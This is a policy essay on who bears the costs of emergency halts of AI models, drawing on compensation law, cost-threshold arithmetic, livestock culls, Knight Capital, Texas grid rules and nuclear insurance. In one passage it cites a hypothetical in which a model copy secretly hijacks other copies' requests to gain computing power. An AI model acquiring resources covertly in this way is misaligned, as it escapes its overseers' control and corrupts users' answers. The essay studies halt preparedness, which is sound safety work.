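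Even then, the provider would have to prove that the breach caused its loss. In *Schneider Electric* (2009), the company sought compensation because the Commission had blocked its takeover of a rival without giving it a fair chance to answer one of the objections. Schneider claimed about €1.66 billion, mostly because it had sold the rival at a loss, but the court held that Schneider's own decision to complete the sale had caused that loss. The court allowed compensation only for some of the costs of the reopened merger procedure. A developer that withdrew a model worldwide after a request covering only the EU could also face the argument that its own decision caused the loss.

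A national authority that orders a halt under the AI Act is accountable to its own country's courts. EU law requires member states to pay compensation for sufficiently serious breaches of that law, and national law can also require it for lawful acts. In the *La Fleurette* case of 1938, France's highest administrative court awarded compensation to the maker of a cream substitute after a lawful ban intended to protect dairy farmers. The product was harmless, and the company bore an unusually heavy burden for the benefit of others. A company whose AI model was dangerous would be much less likely to qualify, but one whose model proved safe might.

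### Would payment make officials careful or timid?

An agency that pays nothing for a halt has little financial reason to look for a milder method. If it had to cover the losses, it might disable one capability instead of the whole model, or check the evidence again before issuing the order. A developer that expected compensation would also have less reason to hide a worrying test result or comply slowly. Caltex's representatives met the Army to plan the demolition in Manila, but insisted on a pencilled receipt for the company's property. Eleven years later, Caltex learned that it would get nothing for the terminals, an outcome that developers' lawyers know about.

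The oldest argument against compensation is that officials who must pay will hesitate to act. Vinson and Higginson both quote a story about the Great Fire of London in 1666, in which the Lord Mayor would not have forty wooden houses pulled down because he feared being liable for trespass, and half the city burned. But he feared personal liability, whereas public compensation would come from taxpayers. In the United States, a permanent federal fund pays most court awards against the government, so the agency responsible might barely notice the expense. The law professor Daryl Levinson argued in 2000 that governments respond to political consequences rather than financial costs. If he is right, compensation would do little to make officials more careful or more timid.

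Regulators that are immune from liability can also be slow to order a halt. Perez records that the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 two days after China did, and after every other major aviation regulator. The agency had little reason to fear having to compensate the airlines, since the discretionary-function exception would probably have protected it.

The financial argument is stronger if Congress makes an agency pay from its own budget. Stopping all of Anthropic's models for 18 days would affect about $3.2 billion of revenue, at the rate reported for July. Few officials would risk a bill near that size on uncertain evidence.

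Paying developers could also reward them for creating danger. Fischel (2004) argues that this problem, known as moral hazard, explains why Virginia's cedar owners received less than full compensation. Owners guaranteed full payment would have less reason to avoid planting cedars near orchards. A developer with the same guarantee could release a poorly tested model, keep the profits if nothing went wrong, and bill the government if it had to intervene. Even Justice Douglas, who dissented in *Caltex* and thought the public should pay for the terminals, stressed that the Army had not destroyed them as a public nuisance.

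This objection is much weaker when the model turns out to be safe, because the developer created no danger. The developer may still have contributed to the mistaken halt by testing badly or withholding information, and a court could reduce its compensation for that. When the order was unlawful and the model was safe, there is little reason to leave the whole loss with the developer, but American law often does.

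### Do deployers have a stronger claim?

A deployer usually did not train the model, choose its safeguards or cause the emergency. On grounds of fairness, its case for compensation resembles that of Baker, since Higginson acknowledged that her misfortune could have happened to anyone. But the deployer's legal claim is weaker than the developer's.

*Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), which Vinson cites, explains why. Omnia had a contract to buy steel below the market price, but the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output during the First World War. The Supreme Court held that the government had taken the steel but had only frustrated Omnia's contract, so it owed Omnia nothing. Like Omnia, a deployer has only a contract with the company whose service the government has halted.

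Other routes to compensation are no easier. Security under Rule 65(c) protects parties that the court wrongly restrained, and a deployer is normally not a party to the case. The battery maker FIAMM lost business when the United States imposed duties in retaliation for the EU's rules on banana imports. In 2008 the EU's highest court refused it compensation, although the company had no connection to the banana trade.

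The fairness case for compensating deployers also has limits, because they choose their suppliers and can prepare for an interruption. If the state promised to repay all the losses of the online retailer in the earlier example, the retailer would have no financial reason to buy a fallback. Covering only the extra cost of switching to another model or a manual process would preserve more of the incentive to prepare.

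People who depend on a deployer are less able to prepare for a halt than the deployer is. If a halt stops a bank's payments, a family waiting to complete a house purchase probably won't have known that the bank used an AI model. It would be fairer to compensate the family than the bank, but the family would find it harder to trace its loss to the government's order.

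## How does the division of costs affect which halts are approved in advance?

A developer that expects neither the state nor its insurer to pay for a halt will consider the cost when it decides which halts its staff may order without asking. People will tend to approve too few halts if they pay for halts but not for the harm that halts prevent, and too many if they would be held responsible for the harm but pay nothing for a halt. Nobody appears to have tested this argument about incentives on AI. The nearest evidence, from farming, share trading and electricity supply, supports it only in part.

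### When is a halt worth its cost?

Suppose that a model will cause harm *H* with probability *p* unless someone halts it, and that the halt costs *C*, counting everyone's losses. If the halt would prevent all the harm, it is worthwhile for society when the expected harm exceeds the cost:

*p* × *H* > *C*

The person who decides may bear only a share *a* of the harm and a share *b* of the halt's cost. If they consider only their own losses, they will halt the model when

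*a* × *p* × *H* > *b* × *C*

Dividing both sides by *a* × *H* gives the lowest probability at which they will act:

*p* > (*b* ÷ *a*) × (*C* ÷ *H*)

Society's threshold is *C* ÷ *H*. The two thresholds are the same when *a* equals *b*, whether both shares are 100% or both are 10%.

If the harm would be $500 million and a shutdown costs $20 million, society should want a shutdown once the probability of harm passes 4%. A developer that bears a tenth of the harm and the whole cost of the shutdown will wait until the probability passes 40%. An official who expects blame for the harm and pays nothing for the shutdown would stop the model at any probability above zero.

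A developer's effective share of the harm is usually larger than its legal liability, because its engineers don't want their model to hurt anyone and a scandal can cost the company far more than a court would award. But a company can't pay out more than it owns. One worth $1 billion can bear at most 1% of a $100 billion disaster, and the larger the disaster, the smaller the share it can bear.

### One alarm, three halt methods

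Most halts are partial, so the developer has to decide both whether to act and which method to use. In an invented example, an alarm indicates a 10% chance of $500 million in harm, which is an expected harm of $50 million. Suspending the suspicious accounts costs $0.2 million and removes 30% of the expected harm. Returning all customers to an earlier version costs $4 million and removes 80%. A full shutdown costs $20 million and removes all of it.

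The total cost of a method is the cost of the halt plus the expected harm that remains. Suspending accounts costs $200,000 and leaves $35 million of expected harm, for a total of $35.2 million. Returning to the earlier version costs $4 million and leaves $10 million, for a total of $14 million. A shutdown costs $20 million and leaves none. Returning to the earlier version is therefore best, because a shutdown would cost another $16 million to remove the last $10 million of expected harm.

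The table shows what each choice costs the party making it, in millions of dollars.

| Who bears the costs | No halt | Suspend accounts | Earlier version | Full shutdown | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | 50 | 35.2 | 14 | 20 | Earlier version |
| Developer with 10% of the harm and all halt costs | 5 | 3.7 | 5 | 20 | Suspend accounts |
| The same developer, if insurance pays only for full shutdown | 5 | 3.7 | 5 | 0 | Full shutdown |
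| Developer with 10% of the harm and half of all halt costs | 5 | 3.6 | 3 | 10 | Earlier version |
| Developer with all the harm and all halt costs | 50 | 35.2 | 14 | 20 | Earlier version |

The developer in the second row suspends accounts instead of returning to the earlier version because this saves it $1.3 million. Returning to the earlier version would have reduced the expected harm to other people by a further $22.5 million.

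Insurance that covers only full shutdown makes the most drastic method free to the developer. Here, choosing shutdown is $6 million worse than the best option, but still much better than suspending accounts. The insurance leads to a worse outcome when the evidence is weak. If the chance of harm were 1%, suspending accounts would be best, at a total cost of $3.7 million, but the insured developer would still prefer the $20 million shutdown. Without insurance it would do nothing, because suspending accounts would cost it $0.2 million and reduce its own expected loss by only $0.15 million.

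Under standard contracts, deployers bear their own interruption losses, which changes the developer's choice. If deployers bear half the cost of every halt, the developer chooses the earlier version, which is also best for society. The online retailer would bear almost all of its $2 million loss under such terms, but the same terms may make its supplier more willing to halt a dangerous model.

A developer's share of the halt's cost doesn't have to match its share of the harm exactly. In this example, a developer that bears 10% of the harm makes the right choice as long as it bears between about 6% and 66% of the cost. A developer that bears the whole cost makes the right choice if it bears more than about 15% of the harm. Only equal shares guarantee the right choice for every alarm, but a rough match may be enough when there are only a few methods to choose from.

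### Which methods will a company approve beforehand?

Staff can use a pre-approved halt method immediately. Without pre-approval, they must wait for a meeting, which takes time but may reveal a false alarm. Pre-approval is worthwhile if the harm done during that delay would exceed the halt costs that the meeting would avoid. A developer that considers only its own losses compares its share of the harm with its share of those costs.

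Suppose that one-eighth of the expected harm, or $6.25 million, would occur during a two-hour meeting. Nine out of ten alarms like this one are false, and the people at the meeting correctly dismiss half of the false ones. They would therefore call off 45% of halts, which would avoid 45% of the cost of halting. The next table shows each method separately, again in millions of dollars.

| Method | Harm prevented by acting two hours sooner | Halt costs avoided by meeting first | Best for society | Developer's share of the harm prevented | Developer's choice |
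|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend accounts | 1.88 | 0.09 | Pre-approve | 0.19 | Pre-approve |
| Earlier version | 5 | 1.8 | Pre-approve | 0.5 | Meet first |
| Full shutdown | 6.25 | 9 | Meet first | 0.63 | Meet first |

The developer, which again bears 10% of the harm and all halt costs, pre-approves only the cheapest method. Society would be better off if staff could also return to the earlier version immediately. Better monitoring would help but would not remove the disagreement. If half of all alarms were real, a pre-approved shutdown would be better for society, because acting sooner would prevent $31 million of expected harm, while a meeting would avoid only $5 million of halt costs. The developer would still insist on the meeting, because its share of that harm would be about $3 million.

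A company's employees also have different interests. The head of a product may lose a bonus if the service is down for a day, so if left to decide alone, they would sign a procedure with too few halt methods. The head of security is more likely to lose their job over an attack and would include too many. The person who signs should be responsible for both kinds of loss, which in most companies means the chief executive. Chief executives are slow to reach in an emergency, but they can sign the procedure months earlier, when there is time to argue about it.

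O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical emergency in which advance approval matters. One copy of a model secretly takes over requests meant for other copies to gain computing power. Between 1 and 2 am, about 15% of the service's answers have nothing to do with what users asked. This exceeds the company's 3% limit on unsatisfactory answers, which automatically cuts off everyone except a short list of essential customers. By 5 am the security staff have concluded that somebody has hacked the service. The chief executive and the head of information security are both asleep, so the team leader consults the written plan and shuts the model down completely. If the plan had required an executive's consent, the essential customers would have kept receiving corrupted answers until someone woke up.

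The same paper leaves open how companies should divide authority, but it offers Toyota's Andon cord as one model. Any worker on the production line can pull the cord to stop the line, and Amazon has given its customer support agents a similar power to withdraw a product. This presumably works because the employer pays for the stoppage. Workers who lost wages whenever a false alarm stopped the line would soon stop pulling the cord.

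An insurer can influence a firm's halt procedure even though the firm rarely needs its consent to stop a system. If the insurer agrees in advance to cover only methods that are easy to verify, such as a complete shutdown, the procedure will favour drastic measures. Waiting periods can have a similar effect, because they exclude losses from short halts.

A halt method can't go into the procedure unless somebody has paid to keep it available. If the developer in the example had not kept the earlier version ready, the best remaining method would be the shutdown, at an extra cost to society of $6 million. The developer would lose nothing, because it never intended to use the earlier version, so it has no reason to pay to keep that version ready. Changing who pays for the halt after an emergency has begun will not make the version available. Deployers' fallbacks matter for the same reason, since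 each one reduces the loss from a halt.

Testing also affects the choice. If nobody has tested the return to the earlier version and it works only half the time, it removes 40% of the expected harm instead of 80%, and its total cost rises from $14 million to $34 million, which makes a full shutdown better. But a realistic test may interrupt service to customers, and the developer bears that loss when there is no danger to justify it.

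### Commercial reasons not to halt

O'Brien and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without a calculation. They expect commercial disincentives to lead developers to prepare too little for halts or set too high a threshold for using them. These disincentives include lost profit, legal claims, departing customers and damage to the company's reputation. They also think shareholders and possibly even regulators may object to a halt once many customers depend on a model.

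When a halt drives customers to a competitor, the competitor gains much of what the developer loses. Suppose that returning to the earlier version costs society $4 million and also moves $6 million of profit to rivals. The transfer doesn't make society worse off, but it raises the developer's cost of using that method from $5 million to $11 million. A developer can therefore bear more than 100% of a halt's cost to society.

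Competition can also increase the number of emergencies. O'Brien and colleagues worry that developers in a race will play down risks to release models earlier, and will then rely too much on being able to withdraw them. They found that some companies had delayed releases for safety tests, while others had rushed. They also suspect that openly available models will soon catch up with any model a cautious company withdraws, which would give the company another reason not to withdraw it.

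O'Brien and colleagues suggest that individual subscribers might receive credits after a halt and that commercial customers might receive money for their business losses. This would be fairer to deployers, but it would move costs back to the developer, which in the example would again suspend accounts instead of returning to the earlier version. They want developers to settle these costs before deployment so that they do not become a barrier to halting. They also recommend exempting emergencies from promises of minimum availability, which protects the decision to halt but leaves customers to bear the cost.

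### Has anyone measured the effect on AI?

No study of AI halts appears to have measured whether companies act sooner when somebody else pays. Perez's analysis of reported incidents comes closest. Nobody stopped the system in 972 of the incidents, although a stop was available in 340 of them. Cost may explain some of these cases, but so may inattention or honest doubt about the danger, and none of his four hypotheses concerns the cost of a stop or who would pay it. The classification is also uncertain, because the two language models that coded the incidents initially agreed only about 60% of the time on whether a stop was feasible.

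His data do show that companies sometimes halt systems at their own expense. Private decisions, such as withdrawing a product, were the largest group, with 76 of the 241 stops he found. The rest came from regulators (58), courts (41), infrastructure providers (34) and automatic cut-offs (32). One of the private decisions was Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, after one of its cars killed a pedestrian. The harm was already public and continuing would have been costly, so the case is weak evidence of how a company treats an alarm that outsiders never hear about.

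A proper test would compare similar alarms, including those that staff dismissed, at companies with different contracts or insurance. Companies have little reason to publish records of these alarms. Other industries have at least tried different ways of dividing the costs.

### Paying farmers for culled animals

African swine fever is a contagious and usually fatal disease of pigs. A farmer who reports a suspected case has to stop moving animals until a laboratory has tested for it, and if the result is positive, the authorities normally cull the herd. *Partitioning, a Novel Approach to Mitigate the Risk and Impact* points out that early reporting imposes the cost of the standstill immediately but does not reduce the farmer's eventual losses. The farmer bears nearly the whole cost of the halt, while other farms get most of the benefit because the disease has less time to spread.

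Many governments reduce the farmer's share of the cost by paying for culled animals. Hanoi set compensation at $1.60 per kilogram of pig in 2019, and *Livestock Development in Hanoi City, Vietnam* reports that the city paid farmers more than $60 million for that year's epidemic.

There is some evidence that payment encourages reporting. *Norwegian farmers' vigilance in reporting sheep showing scrapie-associated signs* surveyed farmers about scrapie, a fatal brain disease. State payment for the control measures was "very important" to 71% and at least important to 87%. But 88% rated easy access to an official vet as at least important, and that is much cheaper to provide. The survey recorded opinions about reporting, and farmers who would like compensation have a reason to call it important.

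*Partitioning* reports that under-reporting is common where compensation is too low. Some farmers sell the pigs that still look healthy and cull only part of the herd. Like the developer that only suspends accounts, they choose a method that costs them little and leaves most of the danger to others.

Late compensation can deter people nearly as much as low compensation. Vietnamese poultry farmers in *The Perceived Value of Passive Animal Health Surveillance* described waiting from several months to more than a year for compensation after reporting suspected bird flu. Many had bought feed on credit that they had to repay within a production cycle of two to four months, so they preferred to sell their birds. A small deployer that had to pay wages while waiting for compensation for a halt would be in a similar position.

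*The Impact of Farmers' Strategic Behavior* models farmers who sell animals early because they expect officials to restrict movement. It proposes paying farmers inside the restricted zone, but stresses that the payment must be credible and known to them in advance. Compensation that depends on winning a lawsuit years later meets neither condition, so it is unlikely to influence which halt methods a developer approves today.

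*An Assessment of the Economic Impacts of the 2019 African Swine Fever* describes a theoretical solution by Gramig and colleagues to the moral hazard that generous payment creates. They would use compensation to reward farmers who invest in preventing disease, and fines to punish those who fail to report it. In AI, this would mean paying only developers that had tested their halt methods, and fining any that concealed an alarm.

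The comparison has limits. Farmers report a disease and officials then order the cull, which is more like a developer reporting an incident to a regulator than halting its own model. Pigs also have a market price, so an official can calculate the payment in minutes. *Risk assessment of African swine fever in the south‐eastern countries of Europe* lists payment for dead animals separately from payment for the time a farm stands empty. Because the developer keeps its weights, an AI halt mainly causes the second kind of loss, which is much harder to value. Farmers also seldom cause the disease, whereas the developer built the model.

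### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Badly divided costs are not the only problem, since Knight Capital, an American share-trading firm, bore its own losses and still did not prepare well. According to the SEC (2013), the US securities regulator, Knight moved a section of code in its order-routing software in 2005 and broke a function that it no longer meant to use but had left in place. In late July 2012 the firm installed new code incorrectly, and on 1 August certain orders set off the broken function, which could not detect when an order was complete. In 45 minutes the software sent more than 4 million orders in response to 212 incoming ones. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

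Knight Capital had several chances to stop its faulty trading system. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails identifying an error, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that the firm kept sending orders while technicians searched for the fault. Its risk monitor could not stop orders automatically when losses passed a set limit. The SEC also found that Knight's written procedures gave employees too little guidance on responding to such an incident. Finextra reports that the loss nearly bankrupted the firm, which survived only because a group of investors rescued it.

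Knight bore most of the direct loss from its failure and would also have borne the cost of a halt, so the decision rule predicts that it would have set a sensible cut-off. It had none, most likely because nobody had imagined this failure. The SEC found that Knight's reviews had focused on listing its existing controls and checking that they worked, instead of asking how the software might malfunction. A firm that puts the probability of harm at zero won't prepare for a halt, however fairly the costs are divided.

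The SEC had already tried to make up for such blind spots with Rule 15c3-5, which governs brokers' access to the markets. It adopted the rule in 2010, nearly two years before Knight's loss. Knight paid $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule, less than 3% of what it had lost in 45 minutes, so the penalty can have added little to its financial reasons for caution. The rule is valuable mainly because it requires firms to build specific controls, whether or not they expect to need them.

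The rule also puts the controls under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions (Federal Register, 2010). Customers who send orders to an exchange through a broker's connection may want to trade more than the broker considers safe. Under one exception, described in the National Law Review, a broker may give a client control over particular regulatory checks only if the client is also a broker, is better placed to carry them out, and is not trading for its own account. A client trading for itself would profit from a looser limit. By analogy, a developer should not let its biggest deployers set the thresholds for their own suspension.

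Many of the required controls are halts approved in advance. The broker sets a financial limit, and the software automatically rejects any order that would exceed it. Firms can still undermine a limit by raising it for a favoured customer. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that supervises American brokers, asks whether firms use software to reverse temporary increases promptly. It also asks how they use tests of their controls to support the chief executive's annual certification. That certification makes the chief executive answerable for controls that might otherwise be nobody's responsibility. Even so, FINRA has continued to find firms with insufficient controls.

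Automatic cut-offs are easier to set for trading than for AI. A broker's losses appear in its own accounts within minutes, and a limit in dollars is simple to program. When a model explains how to make a pathogen, there is no comparable figure to base a limit on, and most of the harm falls on outsiders. Customers whose broker stops trading can usually take their orders to another broker, whereas a deployer may have no working substitute for its model. Knight is also a single, notorious failure, so we can't infer from it how many losses automatic cut-offs have prevented elsewhere.

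### Paid and unpaid power cuts in Texas

Texas has gone further by giving the decision to someone other than the firm that would lose money. During a winter storm in February 2021, millions of households lost power while large industrial users nearby kept running. A 2025 state law, SB 6, created two ways to reduce large users' electricity demand, including that of AI data centres. Utility Dive compares the two methods.

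Texas has two schemes for cutting the power supplied to large electricity users. The first is compulsory for users of at least 75 megawatts that connect to the grid from January 2026. Utilities may disconnect them when power is so short that some customers have to lose their supply. These users must install shut-off equipment before they can connect, so they bear that cost before they earn any revenue. The second scheme is voluntary. The state's grid operator, ERCOT, buys reductions from large users through competitive bidding and gives at least 24 hours' notice. Texas thus pays for cuts when there is time to plan them, and treats emergency cuts as a condition of connection.

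The voluntary programme excludes users that already cut consumption when wholesale prices rise, so ERCOT does not pay for cuts that would have happened anyway. Anyone who paid developers to halt their models would face the same problem, because some developers would have halted without payment.

Texas also compensates large electricity users with extra power if they agree to cut back when told. According to Mondaq's *PUCT Approves “Batch Zero” Framework*, ERCOT will guarantee each user in a new planning process a certain amount of power. A user that wants more, up to its full peak demand, can agree to follow ERCOT's instructions at all times, including to cut back. Extra capacity is valuable because ERCOT has requests for more than 438,000 megawatts, nearly 89% of them from data centres. An AI developer could similarly charge deployers less if they agree to be suspended first. Deployers with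 good fallbacks would accept, and hospitals would pay more to stay connected. A halt that began with the deployers who had accepted would then cost less than one that treated every customer alike.

Users that share a site with a power plant may face stricter terms. The Public Utility Commission of Texas (2025) said that ERCOT would recommend making them reduce consumption before other users with a guaranteed supply do. In July 2026 the state approved an AI data centre beside a wind farm on such terms (Wilden, 2026, *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm*). The data centre must cut its demand rapidly in a grid emergency, and the order limits its participation in programmes that reward users for reducing demand.

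The threat of a power cut without compensation seems to encourage preparation. A legal commentary on Mondaq reports that large projects are adding backup power, batteries and software to manage their demand. The decision rule would predict this, since a data centre that can't prevent a cut can still reduce its losses from one. But the commentary is based on observation from practice rather than a survey, and some of these projects might have bought the equipment anyway because grid connections are slow. The programmes are too new to show whether large users will comply smoothly in a severe shortage.

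ERCOT can buy reductions in electricity use from whoever will accept the lowest price, because a megawatt saved at one site is worth about as much as a megawatt saved at another nearby. AI halts can't be bought this way, because only halting the dangerous model removes the danger it poses. A data centre is also not solely to blame for a power shortage, whereas a developer is often responsible for its model's fault and so has a weaker claim to payment.

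The utility that cuts the power pays for neither the data centre's lost business nor most of the damage that a wider blackout would cause. Because its share of both costs is close to zero, the utility has little financial reason to prefer either outcome, and the decision rule gives no useful threshold. Texas relies instead on a condition in the law, which works because engineers can measure a shortage of electricity as it develops. No instrument yet measures the danger of an AI model in the same way.

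## How could halts be funded?

Texas pays some electricity users to cut their demand and requires others to do so. Proposals for AI address halts less directly. The most detailed ones would compensate people harmed by an AI system, but not a developer or deployer that loses revenue because somebody stopped the system in time. These proposals are still relevant to halts because they change who pays for harm, and lawmakers could extend the proposed funds to cover losses from interruptions.

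| Arrangement | Meant for | What it would pay for | Who decides on a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | AI harm | Harm to outsiders | The developer, under pressure from its insurer |
| Industry pool | Nuclear accidents; some would copy it for AI harm | Harm to outsiders and, for reactors, precautionary evacuations | The developer; for evacuations, a public official |
| State guarantee with a fee | AI harm | Harm too large to insure, and safety research | The developer |
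| Regulator's switch, with damages | AI halts | Interruption loss from needless halts | The regulator |
| Reward for stopping harm | Harm in general | The effort and losses of whoever stops it | Anyone able to stop it |
| Good-faith protection | Halts | Nothing; it blocks claims against whoever halts | The developer or deployer |
| Levy on developers | AI oversight | Readiness cost of public emergency staff | A public authority |

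### Insurance that developers must buy

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes making developers of frontier models liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Victims would not have to prove carelessness, but they could claim only from the developer and only up to a fixed maximum. Every developer of frontier models would have to insure against this liability.

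Trout, an independent researcher, wants insurance to be compulsory partly because liability alone does too little to deter a company that could never pay for a catastrophe. He also suspects that the most successful developers will be those that most underestimate the danger. Compulsory insurance would make even an overconfident company pay premiums now, rather than only face a possible bill later.

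Trout defends a cap on liability against the objection that it invites carelessness. He argues that bankruptcy already limits what a developer pays, and that a legal cap well above that level, backed by insurance, would make more money available to victims. He doubts that raising the cap far beyond a figure such as $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks it would mainly lead them to do less.

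His paper concerns harm from AI in general, so applying it to halts is an inference. An insurer that pays victims but doesn't cover the developer's lost revenue would want halts too readily, because it gains from any halt that might prevent a claim. The developer would want to wait, because it would lose revenue during a halt. They would have to settle this conflict in the policy, long before an emergency. The insurer might, for example, refuse cover to a developer that had never tested a return to an earlier version. Developers would probably halt earlier than they do now.

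Trout expects insurers to inspect developers, model the risks and advise on preventing losses. Competing insurers often neglect this work because rivals can copy it. But he thinks AI catastrophes are so large that insurers would have to combine their funds, which would remove the competition. Regulators could control premiums to prevent the resulting monopoly from overcharging, or developers could insure one another through a mutual.

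Deployers would gain little, because a shop's lost sales during a halt are not the kind of harm Trout has in mind. However, his definition of a Critical AI Occurrence can include a near miss, so a law based on it could cover losses from the halt that averted the disaster, though it would have to do so explicitly.

### How the nuclear industry shares the bill

Trout's model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which governs compensation for accidents at American nuclear power plants. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's July 2025 *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the owner of each site must buy $500 million of private liability insurance. The average premium for a site with one reactor is about $1.1 million a year.

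If damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all the reactors in the scheme, including those that had nothing to do with the accident, share the excess. The charge, which owners pay only after an accident, is the same for every reactor of at least 100 megawatts, up to about $158 million each (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Charges on the 95 reactors in the scheme can raise about $15 billion. If a court finds that claims may exceed this, each owner can owe up to another 5%, or $7.9 million per reactor. Congress then has to consider whether to provide further relief.

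Suppose an accident causes $5 billion in damage. The site's own policy pays $500 million, and the operators of the 95 reactors owe about $47 million per reactor towards the rest. A federal court must also approve a plan for deciding which claims come first, because the payments exceed 15% of the available funds. If the damage were $20 billion, the policy and the charges would provide about $16.3 billion, and victims would depend on Congress for the remaining $3.7 billion.

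Sharing the cost gives each nuclear operator a reason to care about safety at other plants. The plants' owners have a mutual insurer, whose members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects plants and shares good practice. Trout describes a case in which the institute told a utility's board and the regulator that the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer had ignored warnings, and both were dismissed as a result.

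A pool of AI developers would be much smaller. If six developers each owed $158 million, they would raise $948 million. Raising $15 billion would require $2.5 billion from each. If the pool also covered interruption losses, a halt that cost 10,000 deployers $250,000 each would require $2.5 billion in total, more than two and a half times the $948 million raised.

AI developers also compete more directly than nuclear plants in different regions do. A developer could gain customers when a rival's model is halted and avoid paying a share of the bill for a rival's accident, so it might press for a halt too readily. Having independent inspectors, rather than competitors, judge whether a model is dangerous could reduce this problem.

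*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that civilian nuclear power is the closest parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, though it acknowledges that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear than those of a nuclear one.

### Paying for an evacuation before anything leaks

Price-Anderson also covers some precautionary evacuations. The U.S. Code defines a "precautionary evacuation" as one that follows an event that poses imminent danger from radioactive material but does not count as a nuclear incident. A state or local official with legal authority must start the evacuation, having "reasonably determined" that public health and safety required it. The scheme then covers legal liability for the evacuation and the state's reasonable additional costs, so the public authority may recover those costs even if the official acts before a leak.

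Officials could order evacuations too readily because the operator's insurance pays. The requirements that the danger be imminent and the decision reasonable limit this risk. The insurance also pays only if somebody is legally liable for the evacuees' losses, generally under state law.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shows how quickly such a fund can pay. Cover was available by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. Insurance adjusters advanced families money for living expenses and asked them to return whatever they didn't spend. Some families did, sending back several thousand dollars in total. The insurers also replaced lost wages for more than 600 individuals and families. The lawsuits lasted until 2003, by which time the insurers had paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. A deployer with wages to pay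 during a halt would need quick advances like those the families received, rather than payments that come after years of litigation.

An AI law could use the same test to compensate outsiders after a reasonable precautionary halt. But most deployers differ from evacuees, who live near the reactor and leave because it endangers them. Most deployers lose a service they were buying, like a factory that loses its electricity when the reactor shuts down, and the definition covers evacuations rather than power cuts. The liability scheme also largely excludes the loss of property used at the plant itself, so it wouldn't replace the operator's lost income from an idle reactor. If an AI law had the same exclusion, the developer would still have a reason to delay a halt, but wouldn't be rewarded for creating a danger.

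### A state guarantee with a price

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes adapting the layered insurance used for nuclear accidents to AI catastrophes, with private insurers paying first, the industry next and the government last. In return for its guarantee, the government could require developers to have tested halt methods, although this goes beyond the paper's proposal.

Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, questions why taxpayers should underwrite a private technology that, unlike vaccination, does not clearly produce a public good. Her analysis covers only harm to third parties, not the losses of developers and deployers. One reply to her question is that taxpayers already carry the risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that governments can't credibly promise to refuse relief after a major disaster, so people and firms may buy too little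 insurance. It finds that government schemes for nuclear accidents and terrorism have arguably helped by encouraging firms to buy more private cover.

The government still has to set a price for its guarantee. Under the Price-Anderson Act, it once charged each nuclear plant a fixed rate per unit of maximum power, which gave operators no reason to run the plant more safely. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a fee for each large training run based on its estimated risk. The government would estimate that risk by surveying independent experts and the developers, using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents give their own answer and predict everyone else's, and they earn the most for answers that prove more common than respondents predicted. In theory, each respondent earns the most by answering honestly if they expect most of the others to do so.

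Developers would have a reason to understate the danger, so Trout would choose mostly independent experts as respondents and might ignore a developer's own estimate when setting that developer's fee. He accepts that the method needs more testing.

A developer might halt its models too late, because it will have paid the fee before the emergency and the guarantee covers harm it would otherwise be liable for. The fee could counter this if the annual survey included a question on how reliably each developer could stop its models, because a developer with a poor record would then pay a higher fee for its next training run. Deployers would receive no compensation for an interruption, and would probably pay part of the fee through higher prices.

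Trout would use some of the fees to supplement developers' contributions to safety research. Under the formula he recommends, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers each gave $1 million to research on stopping agents safely, the project would receive $16 million, of which $12 million would be public money. If a single developer gave the whole $4 million, the government would add nothing. The formula favours research that several developers find useful, and the public money could fund halt methods that no single developer wants to develop for its competitors.

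### A switch that the regulator holds

The proposals so far leave a commercial model's developer in charge of the halt. An online commenter on a plan for controlling advanced AI suggested giving the switch to the regulator instead, worried that a developer or cloud host would be slow to use it if doing so cost them money. Under this proposal, companies could sue the regulator for damages if it used the switch needlessly. Unlike the insurance schemes, the idea is specifically about AI halts, but it is only a few sentences long and leaves the details open.

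The damages are meant to stop officials from halting models too readily. Take the earlier shutdown that costs $20 million and would prevent $500 million in harm, which society should want once the probability of harm passes 4%. A regulator that bears the whole harm if it does nothing, but pays only for halts that prove unnecessary, will act when

*p* × 500 > (1 − *p*) × 20

That gives a threshold of about 3.8%, which is almost right. If the regulator feels only a tenth of the harm, it will wait until the probability reaches about 29%, which is too late but still earlier than the 40% at which a developer with the same share of the harm would act.

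Who pays for false alarms depends on what "needless" means. If it means that the danger proved unreal, the regulator pays for honest mistakes. If nine in ten halts were false alarms, it would pay an average of $18 million for each $20 million shutdown. If "needless" means that officials had no good reason to act, they can act more freely, but companies bear the cost of most false alarms. Under either definition, somebody has to prove what would have happened without the halt. Congress would also have to change the law, since existing immunities would block many of these claims, and the threat of damages would be weak if a general public fund paid them.

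Deployers would benefit only if the law let them sue too. If only the developer and its cloud host could sue, the online retailer would still bear its $2 million loss.

The earlier objections about attackers and political misuse are stronger against a government-controlled switch. Perez does not propose such a switch, but his recommendations would partly answer those objections. He wants every stop command to carry proof of the sender's identity and authority, with a check that works independently of the agent. He also recommends that emergency orders give reasons, limit disruption to other users and expire unless officials justify renewing them.

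The commenter thought that controls built into AI chips might achieve the same result. Perez describes proposals for processors that stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator periodically renews their authorisation. Because the model would halt if the regulator did nothing, a regulator that had to pay for needless interruptions might renew the authorisation even when it had doubts.

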